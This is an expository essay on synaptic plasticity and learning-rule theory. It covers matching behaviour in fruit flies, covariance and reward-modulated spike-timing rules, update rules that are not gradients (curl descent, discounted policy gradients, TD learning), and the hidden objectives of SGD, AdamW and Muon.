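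Each of 18 flies went through three blocks of 80 trials, with different reward probabilities in each block. Rewards were baited, meaning that once a reward became available for an odour, it stayed available until the fly chose that odour. Over the 54 blocks, the ratio of choices roughly equalled the ratio of rewards, though the flies undermatched, choosing the more rewarded odour slightly less often than the matching law predicts. Their choices reflected rewards from many past trials, not just the latest one, with an average time constant of about seven trials.

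Flies learn to associate odours with rewards in a brain region called the mushroom body. There, Kenyon cells, which respond to odours, connect to output neurons that influence whether the fly accepts or rejects an odour. When dopamine neurons signal a reward, the synapses from active Kenyon cells weaken, which makes the fly more likely to accept that odour. Current evidence suggests that the output neuron's activity does not affect this weakening, so the simplest rule multiplies Kenyon cell activity by dopamine. It becomes a covariance rule if the fly subtracts an expected value from the odour signal, the reward signal or both.

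In simulations, all three covariance rules produced matching, but the plain product rule didn't. It can only weaken synapses, so the synapses for both odours ended up weak and the simulated fly chose the two odours about equally often. Covariance rules also predicted the real flies' choices better on average, although the plain product rule did better for some flies, which tended to match less closely.

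To find out where the subtraction happens, Rajagopalan and colleagues rewarded flies by activating the dopamine neurons directly. If these neurons normally signal reward minus expected reward, direct activation should bypass the subtraction and leave the plain product. The model then predicts that the preference for the better odour will level off at about 75% when only that odour is rewarded, and stay at 50% when the reward probabilities are 80% and 20%. In tests of eight flies each, the results were close to both predictions. In the three-block task, 26 flies rewarded this way matched much less than the flies that received sugar signals, and the plain product now predicted their choices better. Weak activation probably doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of reward produced similar learning in a different arena.

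This is good evidence that an expectation enters the reward signal at or before the dopamine neurons, but weaker evidence about the exact rule. Rajagopalan and colleagues note that adding any term that averages to zero in this task wouldn't contradict their data, and that their fitting method can't handle rules that depend on the current weights or the output neuron's activity. For this reason, *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* (2024) applies a more flexible method to fly choices. Modellers also haven't agreed on what triggers plasticity at these synapses, according to *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026), a review of the fly's olfactory system.

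The task also can't show whether flies would give up reward to match, because matching is the best strategy with baited rewards for an animal that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, as *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* notes. Matching alone doesn't identify a covariance rule either, since *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* (2022) derives the matching law from a different model of dopamine. Loewenstein has proposed testing for a covariance rule more directly by making the reward depend on random fluctuations in neural activity as well as on the choice. A covariance rule would then change how choices depend on income, whereas in a brain that only tracked each option's income, that dependence would stay the same.

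### When the subtraction is imperfect

A real synapse is unlikely to subtract an average perfectly. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studies the rule

Δw = η(R − αE[R])(N − βE[N])

where E denotes an average and α and β are the fractions of each average that the synapse subtracts. The average change is proportional to

Cov(R, N) + γE[R]E[N], with γ = (1 − α)(1 − β)

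Subtracting either average perfectly therefore makes γ zero, and if both subtractions fall short by 10%, γ is only 0.01. But any positive γ keeps pushing the weights up. In a simulation with γ = 0.1, a previously stable weight grew steadily until Loewenstein added a decay term, and then it settled far from its original value.

The choices changed much less than the weights. If an option provides a fraction r of the income and the animal chooses it a fraction p of the time, then near an even split

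p − ½ = k(r − ½)

Perfect matching corresponds to k = 1. When the weights decay in proportion to their size and neural activity varies little between trials, Loewenstein's equations give k = 1/(1 + πγ/2), which is about 0.86 for γ = 0.1. An option that provides 70% of the income would then get about 67% of the choices. The bias affects behaviour so little because it pushes both options' synapses in the same direction, and the choice depends on their ratio. If the weights had hard limits instead, both options' synapses would reach the upper limit and the animal would choose at random.

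Imperfect subtraction also makes the rule less robust to bias in the decision circuit. An exact covariance rule compensates for a slight bias towards one option, because learning continues until both options yield the same reward. With γ above zero, the compensation is incomplete, so the bias affects the animal's choices.

Imperfect subtraction produces undermatching, which most experiments find. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, as Loewenstein acknowledges, because other models also predict undermatching. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2019) attributes undermatching to a strategy of learning over several timescales at once.

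### When the bias takes over

In other tasks, even a small bias can ruin learning. Frémaux and colleagues simulated five neurons that received 50 input spike trains and had to produce particular output spikes during a one-second trial. Each neuron's score depended on how closely its spikes matched its target. At the end of the trial, each neuron received the average of the five scores rather than its own.

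They compared two rules. R-STDP multiplies ordinary spike-timing plasticity by the success signal. Its trace rises when an input spike precedes an output spike and falls when the order is reversed. R-max, which other theorists had derived from the goal of maximising reward, uses a trace that adds up

(actual output spikes − expected output spikes) × recent input

The neuron's membrane potential determines the expected number of spikes. For any input, the actual number equals the expected number on average, so the mean trace is zero and the rule has no unsupervised bias.

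R-STDP and R-max both learned a single pattern over 5,000 trials when the success signal averaged zero. A constant offset of about 25% of the signal's standard deviation stopped R-STDP from learning. With an offset of −40%, its performance fell below its pre-training level, and a lower learning rate didn't help. R-max tolerated such offsets. Larger ones made its updates noisier, but a lower learning rate corrected for that.

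The spike timing suggests that the bias was the cause. When the same input pattern recurs, ordinary spike-timing plasticity makes a neuron fire as early as possible. Under R-STDP, neurons fired their first spike too early when the offset was positive and too late when it was negative. Here the bias favoured a particular wrong response, whereas Loewenstein's bias mostly cancelled out because it affected both options alike.

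Learning several patterns creates offsets even when the overall average reward is correct. Suppose pattern A earns an average reward of 0.6 and pattern B 0.8, and the two are equally common. Subtracting the overall average of 0.7 leaves a mean success signal of −0.1 on A trials and +0.1 on B trials. The bias then pushes the responses to A and B in opposite directions, which can widen the gap in reward and strengthen the bias. In one simulation, R-STDP improved for about 4,000 trials while the average rewards for two patterns happened to stay close. Then a small difference appeared, and performance collapsed to its starting level.

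A critic removes the bias by subtracting a separate expected reward for each pattern. The mean success signal is then zero for A and for B individually, which leaves only the covariance within each pattern. With a critic, R-STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. Without one, it did worse on two or more patterns than an untrained network. R-max could learn several patterns without a critic, though a critic made its updates less noisy and improved its performance. The results were similar in a larger network of 200 neurons that had to trace two paths through space. There, presenting one task at a time in blocks of 500 trials worked as well as a critic, because a running average had time to adjust to each task.

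R-STDP can't train its own critic because it needs accurate reward predictions before it can learn reliably. Frémaux and colleagues consider this a strong argument against it as a complete theory of reward learning, although the brain might train the critic with a different rule. R-max avoids the problem, but it needs strengthening and weakening to cancel exactly for every input when reward is constant, and it isn't clear that real synapses are tuned so precisely. The theory makes the testable prediction that, in brain areas that learn from reward, spike timing should cause no lasting change in synapses while dopamine stays at baseline.

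A bias isn't always harmful. If the most active neuron determines the action and rewards are rare, strengthening whatever was active before a reward can reinforce the right choice. Removing the bias also doesn't guarantee that a rule increases reward, since R-max with its sign reversed is unbiased but minimises reward.

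## What happens when an update rule is not the gradient of anything?

A rule can fail the symmetry test and still learn, as Oja's rule does. But without an objective, no general result guarantees that the weights will settle, or settle anywhere useful, so theorists have to study each rule separately.

### Where curl terms come from

Making the second synapse of the two-input Hebbian neuron anti-Hebbian changes its expected update from (w₁ + 0.5w₂, 0.5w₁ + w₂) to (w₁ + 0.5w₂, −0.5w₁ − w₂). The new update is not the gradient of any function, because its cross-derivatives, 0.5 and −0.5, are unequal. Adjusting the two learning rates can't make them equal unless one rate is negative. Under a metric with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the rule is steepest ascent on ¾(w₁² − w₂²), but the only reason to choose that metric is that it makes the rule a gradient.

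Ninou and colleagues show that the same conflict can arise when every synapse is Hebbian. Under Dale's law, a neuron's outgoing synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Suppose an excitatory neuron A and an inhibitory neuron B both connect to a third neuron, and outside input tends to drive A and B together. Strengthening the synapse from A makes the third neuron more active, which speeds up Hebbian growth at the synapse from B. Strengthening the synapse from B makes the third neuron less active, which slows growth at the synapse from A. The cross-derivatives therefore have opposite signs. This argument assumes weak connections, and the conflict disappears if inhibitory neurons get no outside input.

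Ninou and colleagues argue that curl terms vanish for this reason in a network much like the similarity-matching one. A small version of their network suggests otherwise. Let a be the feedforward weight onto one excitatory neuron, and b the weight in both directions between that neuron and an inhibitory one. Their equations then reduce to

a′ = a − ab²
b′ = a²b

The cross-derivatives are −2ab and 2ab. The feedforward weight descends the proposed energy, ½(b² − 1)a², but the inhibitory weight climbs it, so this is again a game between two sets of weights.

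Experiments have found both Hebbian and anti-Hebbian plasticity, and the type at a given synapse seems unrelated to whether the presynaptic neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. This makes curl terms plausible in the brain but doesn't show that they exist there. Ninou and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent might itself produce different rules in cells with different properties.

### Curl descent with two weights

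Ninou and colleagues use a student-teacher design to measure the effect of curl terms. A teacher network with fixed random weights maps M inputs to one output through N hidden neurons. A student network of the same shape learns to reproduce that output, and its loss is half the average squared error. The student learns by a rule they call curl descent, which is gradient descent with the sign of the update reversed at every synapse leaving certain neurons. The reversal does not move the fixed points, but it can make stable ones unstable.

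The smallest student has one input, one hidden neuron and two weights. If s is the product of the teacher's two weights and the hidden neuron is flipped, then

w₁′ = w₂(s − w₁w₂)
w₂′ = −w₁(s − w₁w₂)

The first weight descends the loss ½(s − w₁w₂)² and the second climbs it. Their contributions to the rate of change of w₁² + w₂² cancel exactly, so this sum is constant and the weights can only move around a circle centred on the origin. At a solution w₁w₂ equals s, and w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂, so the weights can reach a solution only if the sum is at least 2s. (Ninou and colleagues print the dividing circle as w₁² + w₂² = s, which appears to be a slip.)

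With s = 1 and small steps, the two rules behave as follows:

| Start | Gradient descent | Curl descent |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Reaches (1, 1) | Circles forever |
| (0, 2) | Reaches (0.49, 2.06) | Reaches (0.52, 1.93) |
| (2, 0) | Reaches (2.06, 0.49) | Reaches (−0.52, −1.93) |
| (2, −2) | Approaches (0, 0) | Reaches (−0.36, −2.81) |

All the end points have zero loss except the origin, a saddle with a loss of 0.5. From (2, −2), gradient descent goes straight to the saddle and stays there, while curl descent moves past it to a solution. From (2, 0), curl descent first raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5. It doesn't stop at the nearby solution (1.93, 0.52) because only solutions where w₂ is larger in magnitude than w₁ are stable.

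In the first row, there is no objective even in the weakest sense. Inside the dividing circle, the weights circle forever, so no strict Lyapunov function can exist. Shoji and colleagues' result that rules which improve a loss are natural gradient descent doesn't apply in that region.

### Larger networks

In a larger linear student, let E list the errors in the overall weight from each input to the output. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the equations of Ninou and colleagues imply that

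E′ = −EA, with A = |W₂|²D₁ + W₁ᵀD₂W₁

Here W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the readout weights. The diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ have an entry of 1 for each ordinary neuron and −1 for each flipped one. The loss is ½|E|², so it falls wherever A is positive definite. In such a region, the loss is a Lyapunov function for curl descent, even though the update isn't its gradient.

Flipping input neurons makes some entries of the first term negative, but the second term may outweigh them. In large random networks |W₂|² is about 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ is (1 − √c)²/c, where c = M/N is the number of inputs per hidden neuron. That eigenvalue exceeds 1 when c is below ¼, so a network with more than four hidden neurons per input keeps its solutions stable however many inputs are flipped. Ninou and colleagues put the threshold at about c = 0.3 and find that it depends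 only weakly on the fraction flipped. Flipping hidden neurons, which reverses readout synapses, affects the second term instead. Stability then depends strongly on the fraction flipped, and the solutions become unstable once more than half the hidden neurons are flipped, if not before.

Ninou and colleagues tested this in simulated networks of 220 neurons, rescaling the weights after each pass through the data to keep them from growing. Beyond the threshold for input neurons, the weights wandered chaotically and the test error was high. Beyond the threshold for hidden neurons, many networks still reached a low error. When the simulation started 10⁻¹⁵ away from an unstable solution, the error spiked and then fell as the weights reached another low-error region. Ninou and colleagues suspect that having only one output makes this recovery possible.

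Curl terms sometimes sped up learning. In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, flipping a single readout weight, out of 1,010 weights in total, made learning converge faster than it did with gradient descent. The advantage was statistically significant with 500 or more training examples, and some of it remained with up to half the readout weights flipped. It disappeared when the teacher's weights were large enough to make the task much harder. The effect was smaller with a different response function, ReLU. Because all these tasks used random inputs and a single output, we can infer little from them about how curl terms would affect learning on a realistic task.

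### The policy gradient that isn't a gradient

Curl descent is designed to break the symmetry, but reinforcement learning researchers have broken it by accident. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and policy gradient methods adjust its parameters to raise the expected total reward. They usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

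The true gradient of the total discounted reward uses the discount factor γ to discount the rewards that follow each action, and also multiplies the whole contribution of an action taken at step t by γᵗ. Most implementations leave out the γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that none explicitly applied it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

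Nota and Thomas, who revised their paper in October 2026, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, an agent makes at most two choices. If it continues at the first and takes the right action at the second, it receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. The probabilities of these two actions are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The expected update is

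F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)
F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

The first component contains γ because the reward comes one step after the first choice. The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ for all values of θ₁ and θ₂ if γ is below 1.

This update still has an objective in a weaker sense. Neither parameter ever decreases and θ₂ always increases, so every step raises σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), the probability of getting the reward. When γ is above zero, the update is gradient ascent on that probability, with a learning rate for θ₁ that is γ times the rate for θ₂. The counterexample shows that the update is not an ordinary gradient, but the update still does what the designer wanted here. Nota and Thomas note that an update can increase an objective without equalling its gradient.

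Their other main example is more troubling. The agent makes the same kind of choice at each step, and a single parameter θ sets its probability p = σ(θ) of choosing action 1 in every situation. Always choosing action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. The second choice determines the final reward, which arrives whatever the agent does at the last step. With γ = 0, the expected update is

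F = −2p(1 − p)

The update is exactly the gradient of −2p with respect to θ, so −2p is its implied objective, and learning drives p towards zero. But the discounted total, 2p − 1, and the undiscounted total, 198p − 99, both rise with p, so learning leads to the worst possible policy by either standard, with totals of −1 and −99. Apart from a constant, the implied objective is the sum of the first two rewards. The update leaves out the 100 points at stake because, with γ = 0, no action gets credit for later rewards.

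With other values of γ, the update in this example is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), so it has the correct sign once γ exceeds 0.01. Longer tasks can cause the same failure at values of γ used in practice, such as 0.99.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, explains why a γ close to 1 helps. The update accounts for how the parameters change the value of each situation, but not for their effect on how often the agent reaches it. It therefore equals the gradient of the undiscounted total minus an error whose size is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the example, the error is 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p). Nota proves that if γ rises towards 1 fast enough relative to the shrinking step size, any point where the parameters settle has zero slope, which is the usual guarantee for gradient ascent. The proof assumes a smoothness condition that, as Nota concedes, standard neural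 networks rarely satisfy.

The theorem covers the average update over whole episodes, with exact estimates of each action's value. It doesn't show what complete algorithms do when they reuse old data or add other terms. Nota and Thomas point out that methods without the second factor work well in practice, for reasons that nobody has fully explained.

### Temporal-difference learning

Policy gradient methods often rely on a critic that estimates future reward, and the critic usually learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Let V(s) be its estimate of the discounted reward to come from state s. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the simplest version, TD(0), computes the error

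δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and changes the parameters by a small multiple of δ times the gradient of V(s). This moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). It treats that target as fixed, although V(s′) depends on the same parameters.

The asymmetry is easiest to see when states 1, 2 and 3 follow one another in a fixed cycle and the critic stores a separate value for each. Raising V(2) raises the expected update to V(1), because state 2 follows state 1, but raising V(1) doesn't change the update to V(2), so TD learning isn't an ordinary gradient. With γ = 0.9, the matrix that governs learning also has complex eigenvalues, proportional to −1.45 ± 0.78i, so the values spiral into their fixed point and no smooth metric can turn the rule into a gradient flow.

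Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that the values in TD learning still converge to the fixed point under two main conditions. The estimate must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Learning must also be on-policy, meaning that states occur in the training data as often as they do under the policy the critic is evaluating. The average update then always has a component towards the fixed point, so the squared distance to that point is a Lyapunov function. At the fixed point, the error in V is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with those features, or ten times for γ = 0.9.

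Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, relate TD learning to an ordinary loss f, which is based on the gap between the current values and those at the fixed point. The loss adds the average squared gap, weighted by 1 − γ, to half the average squared change in the gap from one state to the next, weighted by γ. From any parameter setting, TD learning approaches the fixed point exactly as fast as gradient descent on ½f would, although the two move in different directions. This makes f useful in proofs, but calculating it requires knowing the fixed point already.

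The update becomes an exact gradient when the process is reversible, meaning that every transition between two states is as common as its reverse. Ollivier (2018) proves in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that TD learning then performs gradient descent on a similar loss, which compares V with the true values, even when V is nonlinear. In the three-state example, the cross-derivatives are all equal if the agent steps either way with equal probability. Many tasks are not reversible; in chess, for example, a captured piece never returns to the board.

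Without these conditions, TD learning can diverge. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) gives an example with one weight θ and two states, whose estimated values are θ and 2θ. There are no rewards, so θ should be zero. The policy under evaluation moves from the first state to the second and then stays there, but a different policy collects the data, so both transitions count equally. With γ = 0.9, the transition between the states has an error of 1.8θ − θ = 0.8θ and changes θ in proportion to 0.8θ. Staying in the second state has an error of −0.2θ, which is multiplied by the feature value of 2 to give an update proportional to −0.4θ. The average update is proportional to 0.2θ, so θ grows without limit. If the evaluated policy collected the data, the agent would soon be in the second state all the time and θ would shrink to zero.

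This update is a gradient, as is every smooth update with a single weight. It climbs 0.1θ², which grows with the squared prediction error. As with the objective −2p, knowing that an implied objective exists is not reassuring unless we also know what it is.

TD learning with nonlinear value estimates can diverge even on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example, though they call it somewhat contrived. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) reports experiments on a spiralling example of this kind, in which learning converged once reverse transitions were likely enough.

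### What theorists can still prove

When learning descends an objective, it never cycles, and the objective ranks the points where learning could end. Curl descent can lack both properties. With s = 1, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on the dividing circle. After an arbitrarily small push along the circle, the weights can travel from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and after another they can continue around to (1, 1). A function that decreased along both paths would have to be lower at each solution than at the other, so no such function exists.

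An update rule that is not a gradient can still have fixed points, where the expected update is zero. A fixed point is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, if all eigenvalues of the update's matrix of derivatives there, called the Jacobian, have negative real parts. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) uses a stronger condition for TD learning, that the Jacobian J satisfies vᵀJv < 0 for every nonzero v at almost every parameter setting. The expected update then points partly towards the fixed point wherever the parameters are. Researchers can look for the source of an instability by splitting the condition into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to nonlinearity.

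Eigenvalues at a fixed point describe only how learning behaves near that point. They correctly predicted that curl descent would leave certain solutions when hidden neurons were flipped, but not that the weights would then reach other good solutions. When there are several stable points, eigenvalues also don't show which one learning will reach from a distant start.

Another option is to change the rule so that it has an objective. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the variants GTD2 and TDC are true gradient methods for an error measure that is zero at the ordinary TD fixed point. Their convergence proofs, much like those for similarity matching, treat learning as two processes running at different speeds.

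## What does gradient-based training minimise besides its stated loss?

Engineers train most AI systems with updates computed from the gradient of a stated loss, but the weights follow that gradient exactly only if the steps are infinitely small and free of noise. Real training takes large, noisy steps, and the optimisers used for language models also rescale the gradient first. Theorists have worked out what several of these departures add to the stated loss.

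### Finite steps

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 on the loss ½w² multiplies w by 0.9 at each step. If a step counts as 0.1 units of time, w shrinks at a rate of −ln(0.9)/0.1, or about 1.0536. Under continuous gradient flow on the same loss, w would shrink at a rate of 1. Gradient descent is slightly faster because each step uses the slope at its starting point throughout, even though the slope gets gentler as w moves toward zero.

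Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, looks for a loss whose continuous flow passes through the points that the discrete steps reach. Let g be the gradient of the loss L, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a time η, the flow on L moves the weights by

−ηg + ½η²Hg + …

where the second term appears because the slope changes along the way. A gradient step moves them by −ηg alone. To make the two agree, one adds −½ηHg to the velocity of the flow, which cancels the extra term. Since Hg is half the slope of |g|², the corrected flow descends the modified loss

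L + (η/4)|∇L|²

In the example this is 0.525w², which gives a rate of 1.05. The next correction brings the rate to 1.0533.

Barrett and Dherin derived this modified loss for gradient descent in 2021. The added term is zero wherever the slope is zero, so it leaves the minima of L in place and only changes the path towards them. It is also the last correction that can always be written as part of a loss, because with several weights the correction of order η² generally fails the symmetry test.

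The method fails for large steps. In the example, a learning rate above 1 makes every step overshoot the minimum, so w changes sign each time. No smooth flow in one variable can reproduce these sign changes, yet gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 2.

### Minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to training on small batches. They assume that each pass through the data (an epoch) uses every example once, in m batches. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the weights after one epoch lie close to the flow on

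L + (η/4m) Σ |∇Lₖ|²

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. The penalty now applies to the slope of each batch's loss separately, and these slopes needn't be zero where the slope of L is zero. The minima can therefore move.

Two batches with losses 1.5(w − 1)² and 0.5(w + 1)² show the effect. Their average is lowest at w = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at 0.533, and the average weight at the end of an epoch settles at 0.541. With a learning rate of 0.01, both figures are 0.504. The shift is towards w = 1, the minimum of the more sharply curved loss.

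With random batches, the penalty has two parts. One is the full-batch term, (η/4)|∇L|². The other penalises differences between the gradients of individual examples, and for a large dataset its strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When the second part dominates, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should leave the implied objective almost unchanged. Practitioners already used this scaling rule, and it held in Smith and colleagues' experiments for batches that weren't too large.

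They also tested the penalty by adding it to the loss explicitly, at various strengths. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 1/512, too small for the implicit penalty to matter much. The best strength was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without an explicit penalty. On the ordinary loss, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With the explicit penalty at 1/64, the same learning rate gave the best accuracy on both.

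The theory does not explain why this agreement is so good. The derivation requires the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch to be small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so batches of 32 make about 1,560 steps per epoch, and at a learning rate of 1/64 the product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call their assumption an extreme approximation and accept that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates. The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty is useful than that ordinary training applies it.

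Later researchers have derived modified losses for momentum, Adam and RMSProp, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the method to networks that learn from graphs, where the examples are not independent. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) instead fits a penalty to the trained weights. It assumes that an extra objective explains why the weights ended up away from a minimum of the loss. This may not be true if the updates have a curl component.

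### Noise that reshapes the loss

Smith and colleagues follow the average of many runs. An older approach asks where a single noisy run spends its time. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, model training as a continuous descent with random kicks, whose strength depends on a "temperature" T, the learning rate divided by twice the batch size. The weights never come to rest, but the probability of finding them in any given region eventually stops changing. Chaudhari and Soatto define a potential Φ that is low where the weights spend most of their time. The long-run distribution then minimises

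(average of Φ) − T × (entropy)

where entropy measures how spread out the distribution is.

Φ, the function that stochastic gradient descent implicitly minimises along with an entropy term, matches the stated loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. In the small image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto examined, the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions.

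For example, let the loss be ½(w₁² + 3w₂²), and suppose that the noise always pushes both weights by the same random amount. The potential is then

Φ = 2w₁² − 6w₁w₂ + 6w₂²

Φ has its minimum at the origin, as the loss does, but its shape is very different. The weights also circulate around the ellipses on which Φ is constant, at a rate that would complete a loop in about 3.6 units of time. This circulation is at right angles to the slope of Φ, so it leaves the distribution unchanged. Noise can therefore give gradient descent a curl component even though the average update is an exact gradient.

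When the strength of the noise varies with the weights, the minima of Φ can differ from those of the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that training spends most of its time away from the minima of the stated loss. Their proof assumes that a unique long-run distribution exists, that the circulation has zero divergence, and that training lasts long enough to reach that distribution, though they concede that engineers train deep networks for only a few epochs.

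Their evidence for circulation comes from a small network that they trained for 100,000 epochs on shrunken images of digits. The changes in its weights had slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals. A slow drift in one direction could look similar, so this isn't strong evidence for loops.

Smith and colleagues challenge the idea that temperature explains why small batches improve test accuracy. The noise model assumes that each batch is a fresh random sample. If each example appears once per epoch, the noise cancels to first order by the end of the epoch. To compare the effect of temperature with that of the penalty in their modified loss, they replaced each step with n smaller steps on the same batch. To first order, this leaves the temperature unchanged but divides the penalty by n. With the learning rate tuned for each n, test accuracy on CIFAR-10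 fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16. This is evidence against temperature as the explanation for the benefit of small batches, but not against the existence of a noise-induced potential.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, study training as the learning rate approaches zero. The weights then stay in one valley of the loss for a very long time before a rare run of noisy updates carries them into another. The quasi-potential measures how hard it is for the weights to climb to each point, and climbing is easier where the noise is stronger.

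Suppose the loss for a single weight has two valleys separated by a ridge. Valley A is 2 units below the ridge and valley B is 1 unit below it, but the variance of the gradient noise is 4 in A and 1 in B. The time to escape a valley grows as e^(b/ε), where b is twice the valley's depth divided by the noise variance, and ε is the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Here b is 1 for A and 2 for B. If ε is 0.1, the escape time is proportional to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for A and e²⁰, or about 485 million, for B. The weight therefore spends nearly all its time in B, although the loss is lower in A.

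These waiting times are so long that the quasi-potential is a poor guide to a training run of ordinary length. Hu and colleagues also assume some noise in every direction, but Chaudhari and Soatto found almost none in most directions.

### Drift after the loss reaches zero

Noise can also affect training within a single valley of the loss. A large network usually has a continuous set of weight settings that fit its training data perfectly, and the stated loss is the same for all of them.

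The loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)² is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Suppose that each training step adds random noise of +1 or −1 to the correct answer, and let r be the resulting error. The gradient step adds ηrw₂ to w₁ and ηrw₁ to w₂. Multiplying this out shows that every step changes w₁² − w₂² by exactly the factor

1 − η²r²

The difference between the squared weights therefore shrinks towards zero. If the weights start at (2, ½), they drift along the curve towards (1, 1). When η = 0.01 and r² is about 1, the difference takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the drift stops.

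On this curve the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, equals w₁² + w₂². It is 4.25 at (2, ½) and falls to its minimum of 2 at (1, 1). *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves more generally that, as the learning rate η approaches zero, training with label noise first reaches the zero-loss surface and then follows the gradient flow of the trace along it. The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps. Blanc and others had earlier found the same tendency, but only over about 1/η^1.6 steps, too few for the weights to move far.

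The second objective depends on the noise as well as the loss. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the drift lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures instead of their sum, and the weights also move randomly along the surface.

Li and colleagues show that the drift can help a model learn. In a linear problem with d possible inputs, of which only κ matter, the number of examples needed with label noise grows as κ log d. Ordinary gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d.

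The theorem requires a smooth zero-loss surface, a vanishing learning rate, and noise that persists at zero loss. With squared error, ordinary minibatch noise disappears at zero loss because every example's gradient is zero there. Language models predicting varied text never reach zero loss, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their pretraining.

### How optimisers change the effect of weight decay

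Most language models train with AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient barely changes from step to step, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves at a fixed speed however large the gradient is. Sign descent is an idealised version of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient.

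AdamW applies weight decay separately, after this rescaling. With decay strength λ, a weight in the idealised version changes at the rate

w′ = −sign(slope) − λw

When |w| is below 1/λ, the decay is weaker than the first term, so the weight moves downhill. Above 1/λ, the decay is stronger, so the weight shrinks whatever the slope. For a convex loss, the weights therefore settle at the lowest loss possible with no weight larger than 1/λ in size. Xie and Li analysed this constraint for AdamW in 2024.

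Under sign descent, weight decay acts as a constraint that has no effect on weights within its limit, unlike the squared penalty, ½λw², that it adds under ordinary gradient descent. For the loss ½(w − 3)², a decay strength of 0.25 sets the limit at 4, so the weight reaches the unpenalised minimum at 3. A strength of 1 sets the limit at 1, and the weight stops there. If it starts at 2, it moves to 1 while the loss rises from 0.5 to 2, so the stated loss isn't a Lyapunov function for this rule.

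Noise in the measured slope can turn the constraint into a penalty. Suppose each measurement includes random noise distributed uniformly between −4 and 4. The average sign of the measured slope is then the true slope divided by 4, as long as the true slope is within that range. The expected update therefore descends ½(w − 3)² + 2λw², which is the loss plus an ordinary squared penalty at four times the usual strength.

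| Update | Final weight, λ = 1 | Final weight, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with a squared penalty | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Sign descent with decay, no noise | 1 | 3 |
| Sign descent with decay, noisy slopes (average update) | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Adam's averaging softens this effect but doesn't remove it. When noise dominates, Adam's denominator mostly reflects the noise, and the average update is again roughly proportional to the gradient. So whether the decay in a real AdamW run acts more like a limit or a penalty depends on how noisy the gradients are.

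Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same directions but nonzero singular values of about 1. Balancing this update against weight decay, as before, limits the weight matrix's largest singular value, called its spectral norm, to 1/λ. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent theory that links the combination of Muon and weight decay to spectral-norm constraints.

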